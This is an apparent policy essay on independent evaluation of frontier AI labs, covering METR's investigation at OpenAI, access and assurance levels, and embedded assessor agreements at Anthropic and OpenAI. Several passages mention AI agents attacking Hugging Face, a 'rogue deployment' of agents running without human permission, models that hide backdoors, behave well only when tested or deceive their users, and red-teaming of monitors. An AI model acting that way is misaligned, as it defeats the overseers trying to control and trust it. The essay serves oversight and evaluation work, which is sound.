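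Small teams do better with narrower questions, such as whether a defence has a hole, because one working attack is enough to prove that it does. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. Establishing what a thousand agents did is harder, because the records an investigator has not read could change her conclusion.

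### Depending on the model under examination

AI assistance relieves the shortage of staff, but it can also make an evaluator dependent on the company it is examining. METR relied heavily on OpenAI, which supplied the evidence, the model used to analyze it, and roughly $400,000 of free computing, about what METR would pay a researcher for a year. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the incident, though METR estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved.

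OpenAI provided some help that the team could not have bought. The company's safety filters at first interfered with the analysis of hacking material, so OpenAI gave the team a version of Sol without them. It also raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A developer that disliked the direction of an inquiry could refuse such requests and plausibly blame security rules or a shortage of computing power.

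Even with generous terms, the model may give a biased reading of the evidence. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents' conduct look more innocent than it was. The team saw no case of Sol lying about the evidence, but they could not rule it out and were not confident they would have caught it.

Human checks help if people choose what to check at random. If an evaluator checks 30 of an AI's findings this way and all are correct, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the findings are wrong, because otherwise the chance of drawing 30 correct ones would be at most 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The unchecked findings could still include a serious mistake. Checking findings also doesn't reveal what the AI failed to report, so the evaluator has to sample the raw material too. For example, to test whether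 its data were complete, METR drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that had written it.

Evaluators could also plant known examples of misconduct in the material and count how many the AI finds. A second model from a different developer would be less likely to share the first one's biases, but a company may refuse to let a competitor's model read its confidential records. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, avoids this problem because the evaluator can run it on a secure machine inside the company. It may be less capable, but its developer has no part in the inquiry. An investigation this important would justify having such a model reread at least a sample of the evidence.

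### Borrowed staff and shared tools

Greenblatt joined the August team on secondment from Redwood. Secondments let evaluators combine rare skills for a few weeks without each employing every specialist. Engineers on loan from a developer would know more about how its systems work, but those who expect to return to their old jobs have a reason to be lenient with their employer. They would be more useful for teaching an evaluator's staff or testing another company's model than for judging their own company's model.

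Shared tools also save labour. METR runs its tests with Inspect, open-source software from the British government, so it does not have to write its own. It still needs staff to operate Inspect and the cloud systems around it. In a vacancy for an engineer to manage them, METR (2026) asked for at least eight years' experience and offered $285,548 to $428,581. Shared tools can also spread mistakes. If three institutes use the same automated scorer and it misreads a certain kind of answer, their agreement will make the wrong result look well supported.

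### Who has the means to evaluate

Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of government institutes to see how unevenly these means are spread. They distinguish two kinds of control that people often treat as one. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the tests require.

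| Who holds what | Name in the framework | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Others hold the infrastructure and most or all of the design | Extractive collaboration | Kenya's institute in the joint exercises |
| The evaluator designs the test but others hold the infrastructure | Dependent innovation | AfroBench, a test covering 64 African languages |
| The evaluator designs the test and holds at least part of the infrastructure, but has few resources | Constrained independence | Sunbird AI in Uganda |
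| The evaluator runs tests that others designed | Execution without design | The EU AI Office in a joint exercise |

In the African projects, evaluators with design authority alone had at most partial independence. Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and both controlled their own infrastructure. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this finding follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical conclusion.

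In a July 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. The British and Singaporean institutes led the exercise and built the analysis tools, and according to the published records, they also ran Kenya's tasks. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people most likely to notice a bad score in Kiswahili therefore had little control over the scoring.

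National wealth does not fully explain the pattern. Canada, like Kenya, has no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises, although the records do not show whether it wanted one. Computing power is not always the obstacle either. A Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card, yet African institutions had no part in its design or analysis. Adan and colleagues attribute this to a combined lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

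By the same definitions, METR's six days of work at OpenAI seem closer to AfroBench than to Sunbird AI. METR chose how to analyze the data, but OpenAI controlled the data, the computing and the model that read the data. METR's wealth and skill gave it a better chance of getting more if it asked, but it could not have repeated the work without OpenAI's consent.

Adan and colleagues recommend that participants in joint tests get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. They also want governments and international bodies to fund lasting institutions instead of single projects, because a team that disbands after each grant cannot build experience or test the next model. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but the public record shows no dedicated computing power to run its own tests.

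## How much access a sound evaluation needs

Even skilled evaluators with plenty of computing power can judge only what a developer lets them examine. The developer might let them question a finished model. It might also show them the model's internal workings, the data it learned from, and the minutes of the meeting that approved its release. How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it wants to make. It needs far less to report that a week of testing produced no dangerous answers than to report that a model is safe.

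### Kinds of access

| Access to | Question it helps an evaluator answer |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the finished model | Does it misbehave when people use it as customers will? |
| Versions without safety training or filters | What could it do if the safeguards failed? |
| Reasoning records | Did it fail a task because it couldn't do it or because it held back? |
| Fine-tuning | What could it do after a little more training? |
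| Internal workings | Does it have an ability or a flaw that no prompt has revealed? |
| Training data and code | What might it have learned, and had it already seen the test questions? |
| Documents and staff | Does the company do what it claims to do? |

If a model refuses to tell an evaluator how to make a nerve agent, she learns that the safeguards stopped this request, but not whether the model could have answered. To find out, she needs a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and permission to switch off the classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. If that version gives a useless answer, she can read its reasoning record and fine-tune it to check whether it withheld a better one. Fine-tuning is especially informative when customers will be able to fine-tune the released model.

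Access to internal workings means access to a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt) and its gradients (which show how small changes to the model would alter its output). Researchers can search activations for patterns that accompany deception, or alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that such methods have uncovered harmful behaviour in openly available models that prompting missed. But as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed model, which its developer keeps on its own servers.

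An evaluator may also need the developer's "scaffolding", the code that gives an agent its tools and feeds results back to it. If she has to build her own and it is cruder, she may underestimate what the product can do.

Even complete access to a model reveals little about how its developer behaves. If a company claims that a safety committee must approve every release, the evaluator needs the committee's records to see whether it met, and interviews to learn whether anyone felt able to object. Brundage and colleagues list informal conversations with employees and attendance at meetings as useful forms of access, since staff know how the processes described in official documents work in practice.

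### What a clean result can rule out

Limits on testing restrict what an evaluator can conclude, and for rare behaviour one can calculate by how much. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent of one another, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An evaluator needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. With 3,000 runs, the chance is only about 26%. Yet a product that handled ten million conversations a day would produce the behaviour in about 1,000 of them.

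By the same formula, if n runs produce no misbehaviour, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 such runs, she can report with that confidence that the model misbehaves in fewer than about one run in 1,000, but not that it never does.

Such numbers are easy to reach with short questions but hard with long tasks. If each agent run takes two hours and the developer allows 50 runs at once, 3,000 runs take five days around the clock and 30,000 take fifty. A tight deadline or a low limit on simultaneous runs therefore means fewer runs and a weaker conclusion.

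The assumption that runs are independent is also hard to meet. If a behaviour always appears in one kind of situation out of 10,000 and never in the others, an evaluator who writes 100 prompts and runs each one 300 times has about a 1% chance of finding it, because her 30,000 runs cover only 100 situations. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger, is even harder to find by asking questions. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, more runs of the same test will not help.

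Deeper access can make up for some of this. Log-probabilities show how likely a model is to produce each possible next piece of text. If a model must answer "yes" or "no" and its log-probabilities put the chance of a harmful "yes" at one in 10,000, a single query reveals a risk that might otherwise take tens of thousands of runs to measure. The method works less well for long tasks, because many different sequences of steps can lead to the same harm. Still, Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer that cannot give evaluators more time could partly compensate by giving them log-probabilities.

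### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out duties under the AI Act, calls on developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code does not define "appropriate" in practical terms, though it accepts three standards: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each standard, and each level includes everything in the one before it.

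| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, reasoning records, helpful-only versions, versions from earlier in training, filters on or off | Standing instructions to the model, topics in the training data, a list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Settings for tools and for running the model, detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | The state of the art |
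| AL3 | Activations, gradients, full access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

They think AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 a release much more capable than the last, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the evaluator's result.

This mapping is their own reading of the Code, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently. They also warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, does not necessarily satisfy the Code. They identify the state of the art largely from what developers have already given evaluators, so it would stay low if every developer offered little. The 20-business-day period is a firmer standard because it is in the Code itself, as an appropriate length for most evaluations.

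The labels are not yet uniform either. Charnock and colleagues put raw reasoning records in AL1. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a taskforce report that adopts their levels, puts those records in AL2. Evaluators would do better to list exactly what they received than to write only "black-box access".

More access of one kind often doesn't make up for too little of another. A complete description of the training data will not make a backdoor easy to find if evaluators can't examine the model's internal workings. A thousand pages of internal records are of little use to a team that has a week to read them and run its own tests.

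### Assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues classify what an evaluator receives to test a model. Brundage and colleagues instead classify how much confidence an audit of a whole company can justify. They worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about what she examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. She might find, correctly, that a company's public chatbot is well controlled, while its engineers use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. Or she might approve a chatbot that the company connects to new tools a week later.

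Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rule out progressively more of these errors. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Typical length and cost | What an auditor could conclude | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Her tests found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take great skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
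| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more; about $1 million or more | She reproduced the company's own tests, and it followed its rules for this release | Problems in areas she did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that relies on tampered monitoring or on collusion between several parties |
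| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has tried to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody designing the checks had thought of |

At AAL-1 an auditor relies heavily on the company's word. At AAL-2 she gathers most of the evidence herself and checks that the model she tests is the one customers use. But she still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her, so a company that set out to mislead its auditor, as Enron did, might well pass. At AAL-3 she gains the authority to examine any area that concerns her and the records she needs to account for the company's computing power, which would make a large project hard to hide. AAL-4 would add measures such as tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several audit teams chosen independently of one another. Brundage and colleagues envision it for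 uses as demanding as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and estimated that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. With heavy investment, it suggested, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though both estimates were uncertain. These dates are optimistic given how little access evaluators have usually had.

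### What evaluators have received

Evaluators have had little time to test models before release since the earliest such tests. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 joint exercise by the British and American government institutes to argue that evaluators with more time could reach clearer conclusions. But evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less in 2025, and SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra in 2026. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they seldom have time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed. Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given an outside evaluator more than 20 business days.

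Some developers have given evaluators deeper access for particular purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores, design details and lists of known weaknesses, so the institutes could target their attacks instead of guessing. At least one developer has also let evaluators fine-tune a model. But Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had shared more about its training data than the minimal disclosure in AL1.

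METR seems to have had the broadest access so far for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how the companies used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

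Prompts alone could hardly have supported that conclusion, because it depends as much on a company's monitoring as on its models. In its June 2026 progress report, METR said that the depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The evidence still had gaps. METR had agreed with all four companies that any of them could withdraw silently partway through, and the companies could also remove non-public details from the report. METR mentioned these cuts only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

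### Why developers limit access

Developers' most serious concern is theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the developer's safeguards. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon leaked onto BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

That is one of the cases that Hurel and colleagues collected for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, and experts from frontier developers, evaluators and security firms took part in its workshops. The taskforce rated the security risks of each kind of access. It rated permission to alter a model as the riskiest, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or insert a backdoor, and queries and evaluation results as among the least risky. The ratings are based largely on expert opinion,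 and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

Developers also want to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who works for several of them might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Researchers have even used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. Some of what evaluators handle is itself dangerous. Someone who stole an evaluator's password could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack, and transcripts of biology tests may contain advice about pathogens.

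The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, concludes that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and should first prove that they can protect it. Even if nothing leaks, a developer's staff have to set up and supervise the access, and a month of testing may delay a release or produce findings about a version that the developer has since changed.

These are reasonable concerns, but there is little evidence that evaluators are a major source of leaks. Many of the taskforce's examples involve other people. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have copied its models' abilities by sending them huge numbers of queries, which doesn't require an evaluator's access. As an example of stolen training know-how, the taskforce cites American prosecutors' charges against a former Google employee.

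### Secure rooms and staged access

Most of the proposed safeguards would let evaluators study sensitive material without taking it away. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let an evaluator examine activations through a controlled connection, or have the evaluator work on its premises on a monitored computer. Similarly, companies negotiating a merger already let a small "clean team" read confidential files in an isolated "clean room", and keep that team out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict.

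A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that hides code and data even from the machine's operator. Running an evaluation inside one could prevent the developer from seeing the evaluator's questions and the evaluator from copying the model. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Enclaves will need to handle large computations more efficiently before evaluators can rely on them for frontier models.

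Access can also come in stages. An evaluator might begin with outputs and reasoning records and receive more sensitive material only if a question requires it. Hurel and colleagues want developers to match access to an evaluator's vetting and the scope of the test, and to issue passwords that expire automatically. They would confine fine-tuning to an isolated environment, where a harmful change could not reach the version that customers use. This removes much of the danger that led them to rate altering models as high risk. It also supports Charnock and colleagues' view that developers could safely offer AL2 today.

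But a security measure can also give the developer more control over the evaluation. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing the pattern of their queries, which would help catch a thief. This would also let the developer see the tests, which Brundage and colleagues want to prevent. A third party could largely meet both demands by holding the logs and opening them only if it suspected a breach.

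It also matters who decides what is "necessary". An evaluator often cannot tell in advance which records will settle a question. In August 2026, METR's team at OpenAI discovered that its data were incomplete only after starting to analyse them. If the developer alone judges each request, it can cite security to refuse one that would embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues would send such disputes to an independent mediator for a quick decision. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without an adequate reason. For example, if a company refused to share records of its computing use, the auditor would report that she could not rule out a secret training run, instead of leaving the subject out.

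## Access by agreement with the developer

In August 2026 OpenAI twice invited METR's investigators back after they found gaps in its data, though no law required it to. Most outside evaluations of frontier models depend on voluntary agreements like this. A developer can end or decline to renew an agreement, or answer requests so slowly that the evaluators run out of time.

A developer's power to withdraw access can limit what an evaluator finds even if the developer never uses it. An evaluator that may lose access next month has good reason to choose questions it can answer quickly. It will hesitate to spend weeks building tools that run only on one company's systems. It may also request only the records that the developer is likely to release, and readers of its report won't know about the others.

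The same power affects what an evaluator dares to report, and it can tempt even one that cares nothing for fees or jobs. Suppose that a non-profit expects to test eleven models in a row, each with one serious flaw that nobody else will find. Every blunt report carries a 30% risk that the developer shuts it out for good. Before the first report, the non-profit might reason that bluntness puts ten future findings at risk, an expected loss of three, and that softening one finding is a small price for keeping them. The same sum favours softening at each later test until only three others remain. By then it has softened seven findings, and the flaws that its last four reports can expect to bring to public notice number

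1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ ≈ 2.5

If it had been blunt from the start, the expected number would have been

1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3.3

The non-profit wrongly assumed it would report future findings candidly, when the same fear would lead it to soften most of those too. The answer would change if the flaws differed greatly in importance, since an evaluator might sensibly let a trivial flaw go so that it would still be there to report a serious one. Real evaluators feel this pressure, as METR's investigators did when they drafted their August report.

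Developers can also distort the public record by withdrawing from assessments without public notice, as the companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had the right to do. Suppose ten assessments begin, four go badly, and developers withdraw from two of the four before publication. Readers see eight reports, of which two (25%) are bad, when the true share is 40%. This can happen even if no evaluator softens its findings. If evaluators had the right to announce that a developer had withdrawn or refused a request, readers could at least see that some information was missing.

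### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down and bring outside evaluators into their laboratories. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer's premises and systems for a period. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic pledged to give its assessors employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same for OpenAI.

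Employee-level access means access to code, models, records and colleagues comparable to that of a staff member working on the same question. This is a lot for a developer to promise, because someone studying whether a model deceives its users could search the training code, rerun an old experiment, and ask an engineer why the team dropped a test.

Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which committed them to less. They promised to work with an outside evaluator, but they could keep that promise while showing the evaluator very little.

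According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI then published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the developer time to fix problems before publication. A delay can serve the public, because describing an unfixed weakness would help attackers. But it needs a time limit, or a developer could hold back an embarrassing report by delaying the fix.

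The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

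### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access". Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who study the same risks, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

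Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. METR had worked under much weaker terms shortly before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto can influence a draft even if nobody uses it, because reviewers know while they write that the developer could stop publication.

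METR's terms are the best that Anthropic offers. The company is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators with narrow assignments need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators with more information can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- Evaluators with employee-like access have similar publication rights. METR is so far the only one.

SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, still needs approval to publish. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic may want to see whether SecureBio handles secrets carefully, which would be reasonable. But SecureBio now has a reason to write a review that pleases Anthropic. Anthropic could remove this incentive by stating in advance what SecureBio must do to get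 more access and wider publication rights, and by not considering SecureBio's conclusions when it decides.

Anthropic's published test of independence says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence because it takes no payment from AI companies. It does less well on operational independence because its team works on Anthropic's laptops, in Anthropic's offices, for as long as Anthropic agrees. According to UA.News, Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The working conditions are similar, but a bank does not choose its inspectors and cannot remove them.

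### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026, with four assessors. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, noticed that the company presented the programme as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI find and correct faults during training. METR will look for unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

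OpenAI chose the training run that METR will study, but METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR can sample from versions of the model saved during training and has access to records of what they did and what OpenAI's monitoring caught. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

Goodfire's role is harder to call independent evaluation. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings during the collaboration. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its autonomy, but an outsider would want to know whether another offer was possible.

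The terms are clearest for Apollo and Transluce. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks, from early December | Began in October 2026 |
| Access | Code, data, training records and versions of models, for agreed claims and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected tests and records | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
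| Payment | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | None; Anthropic supplies hardware and office space |
| Staff | Six Apollo researchers | Transluce staff whom OpenAI must approve | Six METR employees |
| Contact with employees | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
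| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Narrowly defined categories |
| Publication | Two reports | One report, on released models only | No veto for Anthropic |
| Recourse | May explain publicly how redactions limit its conclusions | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the Safety and Security Committee | May question redactions publicly |

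Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can screen embedded staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This gives OpenAI a form of influence that is hard for outsiders to see. A company needs to check people before showing them its unreleased models, but it might also reject a capable critic on vague security grounds. If Transluce published the number of people OpenAI had turned down and the category of each objection, outsiders could see whether this was happening.

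### Attested statements, internal models and appeals

Apollo may publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to this, or look for the gap in the system's records. If OpenAI declines and Apollo cannot get the records, Apollo cannot publish what the engineer said, but it can say that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

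Such a rule is sensible because employees misremember things, and an engineer may know about one system without knowing that another has taken over its work. An attested statement is also worth more than a casual remark because the company has to stand behind it. OpenAI may also have been considering its legal position. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued the company in the same week, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". A company that is being sued has an obvious interest in what its engineers appear to admit.

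But the rule could also make employees say less. When Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns what somebody told Apollo, and if the list of approved contacts is short, OpenAI may be able to guess who. An engineer who foresees this may not tell Apollo what she knows. Apollo could reduce the risk by asking for attestations in batches, or by asking about whole subjects ("list every interruption to monitoring since June") instead of the particular fact it heard.

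Transluce faces a different limit. It will test at least one internal model, available to OpenAI's staff but not the public, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. If the released models behaved well and the internal one tried to deceive its users, the public report would cover only the released ones. A developer's newest and most capable models are often internal at first, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running inside an OpenAI evaluation. The restriction might be easier to defend if it ended when OpenAI released the model, or if it covered only technical details and let Transluce describe dangerous behaviour.

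OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce describes the committee as an independent oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce first raises disagreements about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take them to OpenAI's executives and the committee. If that fails, it can also approach the committee directly.

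An appeal to the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI is useful, particularly for a finding about an internal-only model, because the committee will learn of the finding even if the public does not. An executive who wants to refuse a request also has to consider how the committee would view the refusal. But the appeal can go no further than OpenAI, and the committee's decisions are not public. A neutral ruling would have to come from somebody whom neither the developer nor the evaluator appointed alone.

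### What evaluators ask for

OpenAI's pilots compare well with the 20 working days that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, often calls for. Transluce has six weeks, or 30 weekdays, some of which it will lose to the holidays, and Apollo has four months, or more than 80 weekdays. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under, so readers can consider them when judging its report.

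METR set out further conditions on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. Reuters reports that they included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones, METR also wrote that evaluators' access to code and infrastructure in its proposed study of unreleased models should ideally be comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

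OpenAI's agreements are strongest on transparency. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce goes further and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the results. This constrains OpenAI, which decides every request for more access but knows that the report will include each refusal. Disclosure should also correct some of the bias that arises when the most damaging material is removed from an assessment without anyone noticing.

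The agreements are weaker on private interviews. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors must inform OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list. An unlisted employee worried about a safety problem can therefore approach an assessor, but not in confidence.

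It is too early to judge how promptly findings will be published. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on "responsible disclosure periods", and much will depend on how long those periods are. If a company updates its models every two months, a three-month delay could mean that the public reads only about models it no longer uses.

OpenAI offers assessors considerable access to its code and infrastructure. According to its announcement, they receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. An employee studying deception can follow a surprising result into a neighbouring system, but an assessor whose agreement fixes the claims, models and dates in advance has to ask first. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI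 may refuse Apollo information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, though it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they could be unfavourable. Apollo will find it hard to enforce that last promise, because a company can nearly always find some intellectual property in a record it dislikes.

### The dispute over employee-level access

Critics quickly pointed out that these terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She compared the assessors to an "employee" who could discuss company business only with approved colleagues and had no Slack.

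The complaint about Slack may sound petty, but messages can show what people thought before they knew that an outsider would ask. A safety document might state that the team had investigated an odd result and found it harmless, while the messages from that week showed two engineers still arguing about it. Messages also help an assessor find the right person to interview. At Anthropic, METR's evidence on how much AI speeds up the staff's work included informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

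Tomek Korbak, who has since left OpenAI, was its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. He objected to the whole relationship, writing that the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks, according to *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, an article on the Russian news site Pravda.ru that draws on NPR's reporting. His view is worth considering because he saw from inside OpenAI what the investigators asked for.

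OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can get statements from the company about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that assessors have "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that OpenAI's researchers use.

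The assessors make more modest claims. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It calls the pilot a first step, and it and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. Apollo also calls its pilot a first step towards wider rights of access and disclosure.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, and Transluce's own description is the best evidence for their view. Mowshowitz thinks people should still welcome the pilots, because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, while insisting that they do not meet the pledge. That seems fair, since six people with four months of access to training records will probably learn things that no outsider could learn by questioning a finished model.

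The argument that there are no standards is weaker than it looks, because METR had published its proposals a month before OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic had already agreed to terms that included neither approved lists of contacts nor a bar on results about internal models. OpenAI could have said which of METR's conditions it rejected and why. Its better defence is that an organisation new to hosting outsiders may prefer to start with limited access and widen it if nothing goes wrong. The follow-up with Transluce will test that defence. If OpenAI widens access as readily after a critical report as after a mild one, the pilots will have been a genuine first step.

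### When the evidence is confidential

Editorial control is harder to respect when the developer wants to keep the evidence for a true finding secret, as with one METR published on 5 November 2026. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, which comes to roughly 137 working days, compared with 18 for the August investigation at OpenAI. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

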